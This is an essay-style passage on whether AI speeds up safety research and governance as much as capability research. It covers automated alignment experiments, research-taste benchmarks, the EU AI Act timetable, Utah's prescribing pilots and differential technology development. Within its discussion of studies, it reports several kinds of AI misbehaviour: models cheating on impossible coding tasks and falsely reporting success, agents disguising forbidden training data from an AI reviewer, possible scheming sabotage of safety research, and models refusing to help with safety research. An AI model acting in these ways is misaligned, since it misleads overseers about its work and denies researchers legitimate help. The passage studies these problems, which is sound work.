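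Capability research is mostly normal science and work to improve measured performance, while safety research also includes a good deal of conceptual work. Researchers can measure how often a model lies in a test, but until somebody builds a much more capable model, they can only reason about whether a plan for controlling it would work.

Even good experiments may not settle what safety researchers most want to know, which is whether a powerful model would do serious harm. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can safely deploy such a model just to find out. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as the model's honesty in tests or the patterns inside its network, and then have to judge how much these reveal.

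Other sciences recover from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment, a wrong conclusion could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone noticed, whereas a failed capability experiment usually wastes only time and money. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that capability research can ultimately be tested by measures such as revenue, while alignment research can rely only on fallible human judgement.

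Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a model is secretly dangerous and each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing this. If the studies err independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the danger, the chance rises to about 10%. AI could quickly produce ten more studies based on that theory, but the chance would stay at about 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more hidden assumptions than human research does, because copies of a model have the same training.

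### Stronger models and unreliable researchers

Safety methods have to work on models stronger than the ones researchers developed them on. Today's models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or do something plainly deceptive, and a method that relies on these signs may fail on a model that does neither. Capability researchers have a milder version of the problem. A training technique that works on a small model may not work on a large one, but researchers usually find out soon after trying it.

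One way to study how people could supervise AI smarter than themselves is to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a study that gave this problem to AI agents. So far, people have chosen the measures of success in such work. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if AI agents begin to choose their own measures, a flaw in one could spread to all the research that relies on it.

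The agents may also be untrustworthy. A scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goal, could sabotage safety research or deliberately do it badly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and confirmed no case of sabotage (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research, which would also slow it. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first AI systems able to match top human researchers won't be schemers.

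AI can mislead researchers without scheming. If developers train it to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those people don't notice. It may also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. Capability researchers have to deal with cheating too, but users will notice if a model is less capable than it appeared, while false evidence of safety may go undetected until the model does harm.

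### Does safety research need longer chains of thought?

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggested that faster economic growth might be bad news. It is the source of the argument, mentioned earlier, that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many workers. Yudkowsky thought that safe AI would need a deep mathematical theory in which each insight builds on the last, whereas people could assemble unsafe AI from many separately developed pieces. He also expected unsafe AI to benefit more from raw computing power. Growth brings more people and computers to both kinds of work, so it would help unsafe AI more.

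Suppose safety research needs twelve insights in sequence, each of which takes a year. Suppose also that capability research needs 240 person-years of work that any number of people can share, and that twenty people are working on it.

| What changes | Time for capability research | Time for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years | 12 years |
| Ten times as many researchers | 1.2 years | 12 years |
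| Every researcher works ten times faster | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Ten times as many, each working twice as fast | 0.6 years | 6 years |

Katja Grace replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth should have the opposite effect. If the population stays the same size and everybody becomes more productive, each researcher gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have split, which helps work that is hard to divide. Yudkowsky's argument applies when growth adds researchers, and Grace's applies when it makes each one faster. AI does both, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model and each copy does many tasks faster than a person. The more of the gain that comes from extra copies, the better Yudkowsky's argument applies.

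One commenter objected to Yudkowsky's post because they thought the argument depended on so many separate claims that it had less than a 1% chance of describing the most important effect of growth. Yudkowsky answered that a long enough list of supposed requirements can make almost anything look improbable, even a Moon landing. Another commenter noted that institutions such as peer review already help people divide work that seems to need a single mind. A third suspected that progress in computer chips depended more on sequential steps than safety research did, because the chip industry already had plenty of money while safety research had very little.

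Capability research also has sequential steps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* studies what happens if only a limited amount of research can usefully go on at once. If better technology raises that limit more slowly than the supply of research grows, self-improving AI can still cause explosive progress, but at a slower pace.

The safety research Yudkowsky had in mind was a theory of how an AI could improve itself without changing its goals. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on existing models, many of which can run at the same time. His argument is therefore strongest for theoretical and conceptual work.

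### Shared tools

*Automated AI R&D and AI alignment*, an online essay, points out that many alignment tasks are ordinary software and machine-learning engineering: writing and debugging code, using computing power and finding good training data. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith adds that alignment researchers can use the same AI tools for coding, writing and brainstorming as everyone else. Agents that can run capability experiments can usually run safety experiments too.

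Safety researchers also have some advantages. They can inspect and change a model's internals far more freely than neuroscientists can with a brain, and their experiments run at the speed of computers. Carlsmith believes these experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, although this could change if researchers had to train many large models from scratch.

Companies have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem of checking AI work, because an AI that flatters its evaluators or cheats on tests is bad at capability research and most other jobs. However, Carlsmith worries that companies may first automate capability research, where scores are plentiful, and learn to evaluate harder kinds of work only "with too little time left".

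### AI agents that reduce alignment failures

The best evidence that some safety research can keep pace comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents tried to reduce ten common failures in small open models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), deception, and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to obey a harmful request).

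Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted the result for the other agents to read. Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five public tests and another that they hid from the agents. They banned the use of test data and answers copied from a stronger model, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

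The top method improved the model's result on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

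Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the AI. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the winning AI method was the highest-scoring of about 150, which exaggerates how good it is because the scores were noisy. But the agents did no better when they started from human ideas, so they did not seem to need help choosing a direction.

A statistically clear improvement can still leave most of a failure uncorrected. In a set of single runs on sycophancy, the winning methods closed between 17% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Agents that could read one another's results closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for agents that couldn't. This suggests that the work divides well among agents that share what they learn, although one run of each kind is weak evidence.

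Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72% after Anthropic's full training. The score covered only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe in general. Still, AI models will have to do this kind of task if each generation is to help make the next one safe.

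The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. A few tried to disguise forbidden training data so that the AI reviewing their plans wouldn't recognize it. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability as models get stronger, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. In twenty days, one chip can run 960 half-hour experiments but only four five-day ones. More chips would allow more five-day experiments at once, but none of them would finish sooner.

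### Choosing between research proposals

Chen and colleagues chose the failures and the tests, so their agents didn't have to decide which problems mattered. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied a task closer to that decision, asking AI models which of two safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with those of experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements. Baig and colleagues kept two proposals for comparison only if one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart.

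This left 92 pairs. The scores of other researchers, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the worst 41%, while guessing would give 50%. Sarah Wang tested three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), and two scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The results do suggest that several months of progress on other tasks brought no obvious progress on this one.

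Some of the errors may be easy to fix. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Models also chose differently when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

The human answers are uncertain too. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Working alone, they had 90 minutes to judge fifteen proposals, or six minutes per proposal, which a reader of *TASTE* on an online forum said was too little for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

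Other tests avoid part of this problem. For *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues reconstructed research plans from published machine-learning papers and planted a flaw in a copy of each. Models had to pick the sounder plan in each pair, regardless of the order in which they appeared. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, although about 14% of the pairs were probably defective. Finding a flaw in a method therefore seems easier for AI than judging a project's value.

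AI models' weak judgement about what to work on isn't limited to safety research. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature up to 2025 and proposed new research in four areas. Experts compared these proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals trailed the published work most on expected chance of success.

### Designing experiments

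AI does much better when someone else has chosen the problem and how to score the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip.

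Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem. A model's multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed to reach it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needs about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. A model attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

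The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI has recently become much faster at reaching a good result, but its best results have improved more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 AI solutions they classified, or in any of the human solutions.

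In another experiment, the models could not see the score on four of the problems and had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the human experts had been able to see the score. But the drop is what one would expect if AI's advantage depends partly on having a clear measure of success.

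### Why the two results are hard to compare

The tests in *TASTE* and *TasteVal* differ in too many ways besides their subject to show that AI is bad at safety research and good at capability research.

| | *TASTE* | *TasteVal* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the better of two research proposals | Plan a series of experiments on a fixed problem |
| Field | AI safety | AI development, including some work on alignment |
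| Correct answer | What experienced researchers prefer | A measured result |
| Feedback during the task | None | A score after each successful experiment |
| Human comparison | Agreement between researchers | The best expert attempt on each problem |

Claude Opus 5 seems to be excellent at learning from experiments but poor at predicting which proposals experts will like. It matched the best experts on four of the *TasteVal* problems and found most of the planted flaws in *Tampered ML*, yet scored near chance on *TASTE*. Since the model was the same, the contrast could come from the field, the task or the lack of feedback. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask models to choose between proposals for capability research, or give them safety problems with measured results. Chen and colleagues' experiment resembles the second test, and AI did well there, so the lack of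 feedback probably matters more than the field.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Estimates from inside AI laboratories are rougher. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

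The 26% measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of at most 1.35. The real figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower if the tasks Claude leads never held anything up. The 26% also covers all of the company's research, so it doesn't show whether safety teams gain as much as capability teams.

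The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development a great deal. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

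Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing version of the AI Futures Project's model. This raised the probability of runaway progress caused only by AI's improving choice of experiments, with no additional computing power, from 51% to 88%. It also moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because their problems were small, had quick and reliable scores, and didn't test whether AI can choose which problems to solve. Capability research, like safety research, also involves larger problems, slower or less reliable scores, and choosing which problems to solve, so it may not accelerate as smoothly as the trend suggests.

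### Which safety work can keep pace

| Kind of safety work | How people can check it | Likely speed compared with capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing known failures that have good tests | Scores, including on hidden tests | Similar |
| Building software that monitors and restricts AI | Simulated attacks | Similar, unless real attacks differ from simulated ones |
| Studying how models work and how their behaviour changes in new situations | Further experiments | Similar for short experiments, slower for long ones |
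| Mathematical theory | Proofs | Fast for proofs, slower for deciding what to prove |
| Choosing which dangers and plans deserve attention | Expert opinion | Slower |
| Deciding whether a stronger model is safe to deploy | Judgement of many related pieces of evidence | Slowest |

Only the first row has direct experimental support. The other rows are inferences from how people check each kind of work, and better checking methods could change them.

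Even a small part of safety research that AI doesn't speed up can delay the whole effort. Suppose that without AI's help, dangerously capable AI would arrive in ten years and the methods for making it safe in eight. If capability research became five times faster, dangerously capable AI would arrive in two years, so safety research would have to become at least four times faster to be ready. If AI did 70% of the safety work instantly but the other 30% took as long as before, safety research would become only 3.3 times faster and would finish about five months too late. Delaying the training or release of the dangerous model by five months would make up the difference, as would speeding up part of the remaining 30%.

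Carlsmith proposes using the fast kinds of research to speed up the slow ones. Automated researchers could run many experiments on how people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. This would test a checking method against known answers before anybody relied on it for safety research. The test would be harder to run for conceptual safety work, where experts often disagree on the answer.

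## Laws, institutions and human decisions

A method for making AI safe protects people only if the companies that build AI use it. Some companies delay risky models voluntarily, but others may not take precautions until a law requires them to. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the problem, and enough people with power have to agree to act. Officials then draft a rule, a legislature or agency passes it, regulators enforce it, and lawmakers revise it if it works badly.

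| Step | What AI can shorten | What sets the minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Reading reports, finding patterns in data | Harms that take years to appear |
| Agreeing | Summarising evidence, suggesting compromises | Persuading people, including those who gain from delay |
| Drafting | Writing and checking text, sorting public comments | Bargaining, legal minimum periods for comment |
| Passing | Very little | Parliamentary sessions, votes, ratification |
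| Enforcing | Screening records and images | Time for companies to comply, inspections, court cases |
| Revising | Analysing results | Waiting for results, then repeating most of the other steps |

Some legislatures have rigid calendars. Utah's meets for 45 days a year, starting in January. Unless the state calls a special session, legislators can't vote on a problem that officials notice in April until nine months later, even if AI drafts the bill the same day.

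The bottleneck formula applies here because the steps mostly happen one after another. In the earlier example with two dates, a protection had to arrive 2.5 times sooner to break even against a hazard that arrived ten times sooner. A law can arrive 2.5 times sooner only if the steps that AI doesn't speed up took no more than 40% of the original time.

### A European timetable that slipped

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in 2021, and the final text came out in July 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as screening job applicants and controlling critical infrastructure. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules.

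To comply easily with the EU's AI Act, companies need technical standards that turn its general requirements into specific ones. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, eighteen months after the original deadline. Meanwhile, between early 2025 and 2026, the share of software flaws that language models found in the CyberGym test more than quadrupled.

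The Act will have taken more than seven years from proposal to full effect, and more than half of that time falls after the text was final, so faster drafting by the Commission would have saved little time. AI could have helped write the standards, but standards committees work by consensus among experts from many countries and companies, who still have to read the text and agree on it.

The postponement matters less for catastrophic risk than for ordinary harms, because the rules most relevant to catastrophe began to apply on schedule in August 2025. These are the rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. They also lack standards, and the Commission hasn't yet asked for any. It refers companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

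European lawmakers were much faster when they changed the Act. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it became law about six months later. The same amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, this ban takes effect in December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal. Few politicians would defend such systems, and a ban can take effect without technical standards.

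A quick decision to wait doesn't solve the original problem, though. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says the high-risk rules demand too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried a more flexible approach. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of AI Policy, which can suspend a state rule for one company for up to a year, and extend the suspension twice, if the regulator for that industry agrees. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that the aim was to respond "in an agile manner" as AI disrupts industries.

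In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Human checks | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
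| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No limit given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | None given |

To move to the next stage, the system must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The pilot could go from full supervision to spot checks in twelve weeks, but a missed target stops the advance. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". A severe adverse event or critical failure puts physicians back in charge of every prescription.

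An earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows that the state can revise a pilot's terms quickly and without a new law. Doctronic was originally going to reach its second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Within about a year, the office changed this to 250 for each group of medicines, so that good results with one group couldn't hide a lack of evidence about another. It also removed two drugs from the list.

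Utah's process is fast partly because few people can block it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, which has only an advisory role, asked officials to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that a physician was still checking every renewal. The board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals with the state's AI policy office. Utah can't suspend federal law, however. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke said that the Nolla system may count as a medical device, in which case it might need federal approval.

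Small trials can miss rare harms. A system that seriously injured 3% of its patients would still have about a one in twenty chance of injuring none of the first 100. A system that seriously injured 0.6% would have about the same chance of injuring none of the first 500. Trials like these may be good enough for acne cream, since officials can stop the pilot after the first injury and most of the harm stays small. Nobody could learn this way about a technology whose first failure could kill millions. The Utah office says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm gets larger and harder to undo.

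### Richer societies and stricter policy

Faster technological progress could also make governments more careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people care more about safety as they get richer, so acceleration can bring strict policy sooner.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner balances safety against consumption. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner accepts every risky new technology and the hazard rate rises. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose if civilisation ends, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Others later proposed the same pattern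 for pollution.

In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if doubling a person's consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar to them. In the simulation, doubling consumption cuts that value by 65%, and giving up 1% of consumption then hurts 29% less than before the doubling. If doubling consumption only halved the value of an extra dollar, even the best policy would lower the hazard rate too slowly, and catastrophe would be certain. A society that kept its consumption constant and spent all its growth on safety must also be able to lower the hazard rate.

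Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that extra consumption loses its value this quickly. The planner doesn't need to care much about distant generations either, since the simulation discounts the future by 2% a year, which is normal in economics. There is also some evidence that concern for safety has grown. Three hundred years ago, almost nobody had the idea that humanity might destroy itself. In 2020 Toby Ord estimated that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on preventing this. That is only about a millionth of world output, but it leaves out regulation and measures taken mainly for other reasons.

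The argument assumes that policy is both good and immediate. If technology and wealth grew ten times faster, the hazard rate in the simulation would peak in about two and a half years instead of 25. The simulation's planner could respond immediately, but the AI Act will have taken almost three times as long as those two and a half years to come fully into effect.

Adding a delay to the simulation shows how much this matters. Suppose lawmakers always have the policy that would have been best some years earlier. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, the hazard rate is then higher than under the best current policy by a factor of about r^1.2, where r is how many times technology has multiplied during the delay. After a five-year delay at 2% growth, r is 1.11 and the hazard rate is 13% too high. At 20% growth, r is 2.72 and the hazard rate is 3.3 times too high. Faster growth still shortens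 the time at each technology level to a tenth, so the net effect depends on the length of the delay:

| Delay in policy | Cumulative risk with tenfold faster growth, as a share of the risk at normal speed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 5 years | 29% |
| 10 years | 87% |
| 15 years | 255% |

Acceleration therefore lowers the total risk for delays of up to almost eleven years. If AI also made lawmaking ten times faster, the first row would apply whatever the original delay. The figures for long delays are rough because the formula ignores the early period when the best policy is to make no sacrifices.

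### Too little spending on prevention

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley judge how far actual policy falls short by applying the cost–benefit test that US agencies use for road safety or pollution. They describe a programme that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, early detection of pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people during those years by at least 0.1 percentage points.

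That reduction would save an average of 181,500 American lives. US agencies value a life by how much people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley use $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the whole benefit at 7% a year as if it all arrived after ten years. The programme is still worth $646 billion, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

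The least well-supported number is the 0.1 points, which is the two philosophers' own judgement. But the programme would break even at about 0.06 points, and the case for its pandemic measures doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented disasters. Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, lowering the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

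Wealth alone doesn't solve this problem. A $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would fail the test for the United States alone, though it could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost. But each country may wait for the others to pay.

Underspending makes the world more dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily reverse the effect of acceleration. Suppose the planner in the simulation always acted as though civilisation were worth a tenth of its real value. Once sacrifices had begun, the hazard rate would be about six times as high at each technology level. It would still fall as people got richer, and faster growth would still shorten the time spent at each level. A gap between actual and ideal policy could reverse the effect if it widened as technology sped up, as it does when laws take a fixed number of years to pass.

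### AI tools for governance

AI might narrow that gap. The evidence is best for tools that help people notice problems. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among hundreds of entrants in a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus. Developers could tell which methods worked because the questions had answers within a few months, but they can't get such feedback on forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe.

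AI can also monitor places that inspectors rarely visit. In 2024, researchers using it to search satellite images found that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Finding a boat is now faster, but a government still has to send somebody to stop it and then prove its case in court.

Better monitoring does even less when governments don't want an agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of sensors that detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but still isn't in force, because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so. Reliable verification can make governments more willing to join a treaty, but it hasn't persuaded these countries to ratify this one.

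The most direct evidence on negotiation comes from an experiment that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Groups of British participants discussed divisive political questions, and an AI system wrote statements meant to express each group's shared view. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions moved closer together. But the participants had no power to lose and no promises to keep afterwards, which made their task much easier than negotiating a treaty between rivals.

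Drafting should be easier to speed up than other parts of lawmaking. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write its laws and expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster, though the country has no parliament that can reject a law. AI could also create more work for officials. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules, and investigators later found that almost 18 million were fake. Language models make fake comments easier to write and harder to recognise.

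Some agreements may be possible only before AI is powerful enough to help with them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of promises to share power after advanced AI arrives. A government has much more reason to make such a promise while it doesn't know whether it will win the race to build advanced AI than after it has won.

### Is governance slow by nature?

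Recordings of the meetings during the Cuban Missile Crisis support Robert Kennedy's remark, quoted by MacAskill and Moorhouse, that a decision within 24 hours would have been riskier. President Kennedy saw the photographs of the Soviet missiles on the first morning, and that day he expected to bomb the sites. He and his advisers argued for most of a week before he chose a naval blockade. None of them knew that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which the troops might have used against an invasion. Faster analysis of the photographs would have saved very little time, because the advisers mostly needed the week to change their minds. An AI adviser could have raised the objections to an air strike sooner, but the President would still have needed time to weigh them.

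Other delays in the Cuban missile crisis were useless. One of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington, and the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line the following year.

Governments can also act within days if they have made the hard decisions in advance. In 2001 the European Union passed a law that allowed it to give large groups of refugees immediate protection. Ministers first used the law eight days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Lawmakers had already done the drafting and most of the bargaining. However, they knew roughly what to prepare for because they had seen earlier refugee crises, and lawmakers preparing for a new technology may not have that knowledge.

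People could avoid many of the remaining delays by letting AI systems make the decisions. Whether they should depends partly on whether an institution's legitimacy comes from its procedures or its competence, a question *AI as Normal Technology* raises. A faster and more accurate AI regulator might be acceptable if competence is enough, but if citizens need to be able to understand and reject a decision, they need time to do so.

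Within one country, governance seems to be slow mainly because of habits and rules that people can change. Utah revised its pilot without waiting for the legislature, and European lawmakers passed an amendment in six months, though the original law had taken them more than three years. The time needed to deliberate and to see a policy's results is harder to cut, but it need not be seven years. Agreements between rival states are more likely to be inherently slow, because any government that expects to gain from waiting can refuse to sign.

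## Changing the relative speeds on purpose

Governments, companies and donors can influence the order in which AI produces inventions by spending more on protections, holding back dangerous technologies, or both. This policy is known as differential technology development.

Bostrom proposed changing the relative speeds of technologies in 2002 because he doubted that bans would work. He thought somebody would build any technology that was profitable and needed no rare materials or large factories, and a single breach of a ban on a self-copying weapon could be fatal. He thought people had more power over how fast technologies developed, and perhaps over their order, than over whether they were built. In a passage that Nielsen reprints, Bostrom calls for faster progress on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and slower progress on biological weapons. He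 counted a discovery that helps attackers and defenders equally as neutral, unless a responsible country made it.

Twenty years later, a working paper from Oxford by Jonas Sandbrink, Anders Sandberg and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research policy. They observe that responsible innovation efforts mostly try to improve one technology at a time, and propose changing the relative timing of several. Their precedent is climate policy, which has favoured low-emission technologies for decades. They also distinguish three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, such as a genetic change that stops a laboratory bacterium from surviving outdoors. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, limits the harm without changing the dangerous technology. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides the same benefit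 at less risk.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised the idea among technologists as "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) objects to plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it well. He prefers protections that people can use without a central authority. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, governments have less reason to restrict people's movements during an epidemic.

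In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the idea to AI itself. They want to speed up certain AI tools, including those for forecasting, negotiating, verifying treaties, screening for pathogens and automating alignment research. They doubt that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades, since companies will build whatever is profitable. But when AI is improving fast, a few months could determine whether a protection arrives before the danger it addresses. They suggest collecting training data for these tasks, writing tests that give a clear score, persuading AI companies to set aside computing power, and making the tools easy to adopt. The tests may be especially useful, because AI has so far done much better at safety research when it received a score.

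### What each measure does to the two dates

These measures work differently in the earlier two-date model, which has 18 years of protective research and 12 of deployment. AI again speeds up the hazard and the protective research tenfold but does not speed up deployment.

| Change | Hazard arrives | Protection arrives | Unprotected period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 2 | Year 13.8 | 11.8 years | 11.1% |
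| Delay the hazard by a year | Year 3 | Year 13.8 | 10.8 years | 10.2% |
| Make protective research twice as fast again | Year 2 | Year 12.9 | 10.9 years | 10.3% |
| Make deployment twice as fast | Year 2 | Year 7.8 | 5.8 years | 5.6% |
| Halve AI's speed-up of all research | Year 4 | Year 15.6 | 11.6 years | 11.0% |
| Do without AI | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years | 9.5% |

As before, faster deployment helps most. Halving AI's help with research hardly changes the risk, because it delays both the hazard and the protection by about two years.

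Doing without AI lowers the risk only because AI makes the protection arrive 2.2 times sooner, which is less than the 2.5 times needed to break even. If AI had also doubled the speed of deployment, the protection would arrive 3.8 times sooner, and doing without AI would raise the risk from 5.6% to 9.5%. Slowing AI down can therefore lower the risk from one hazard while raising it from another.

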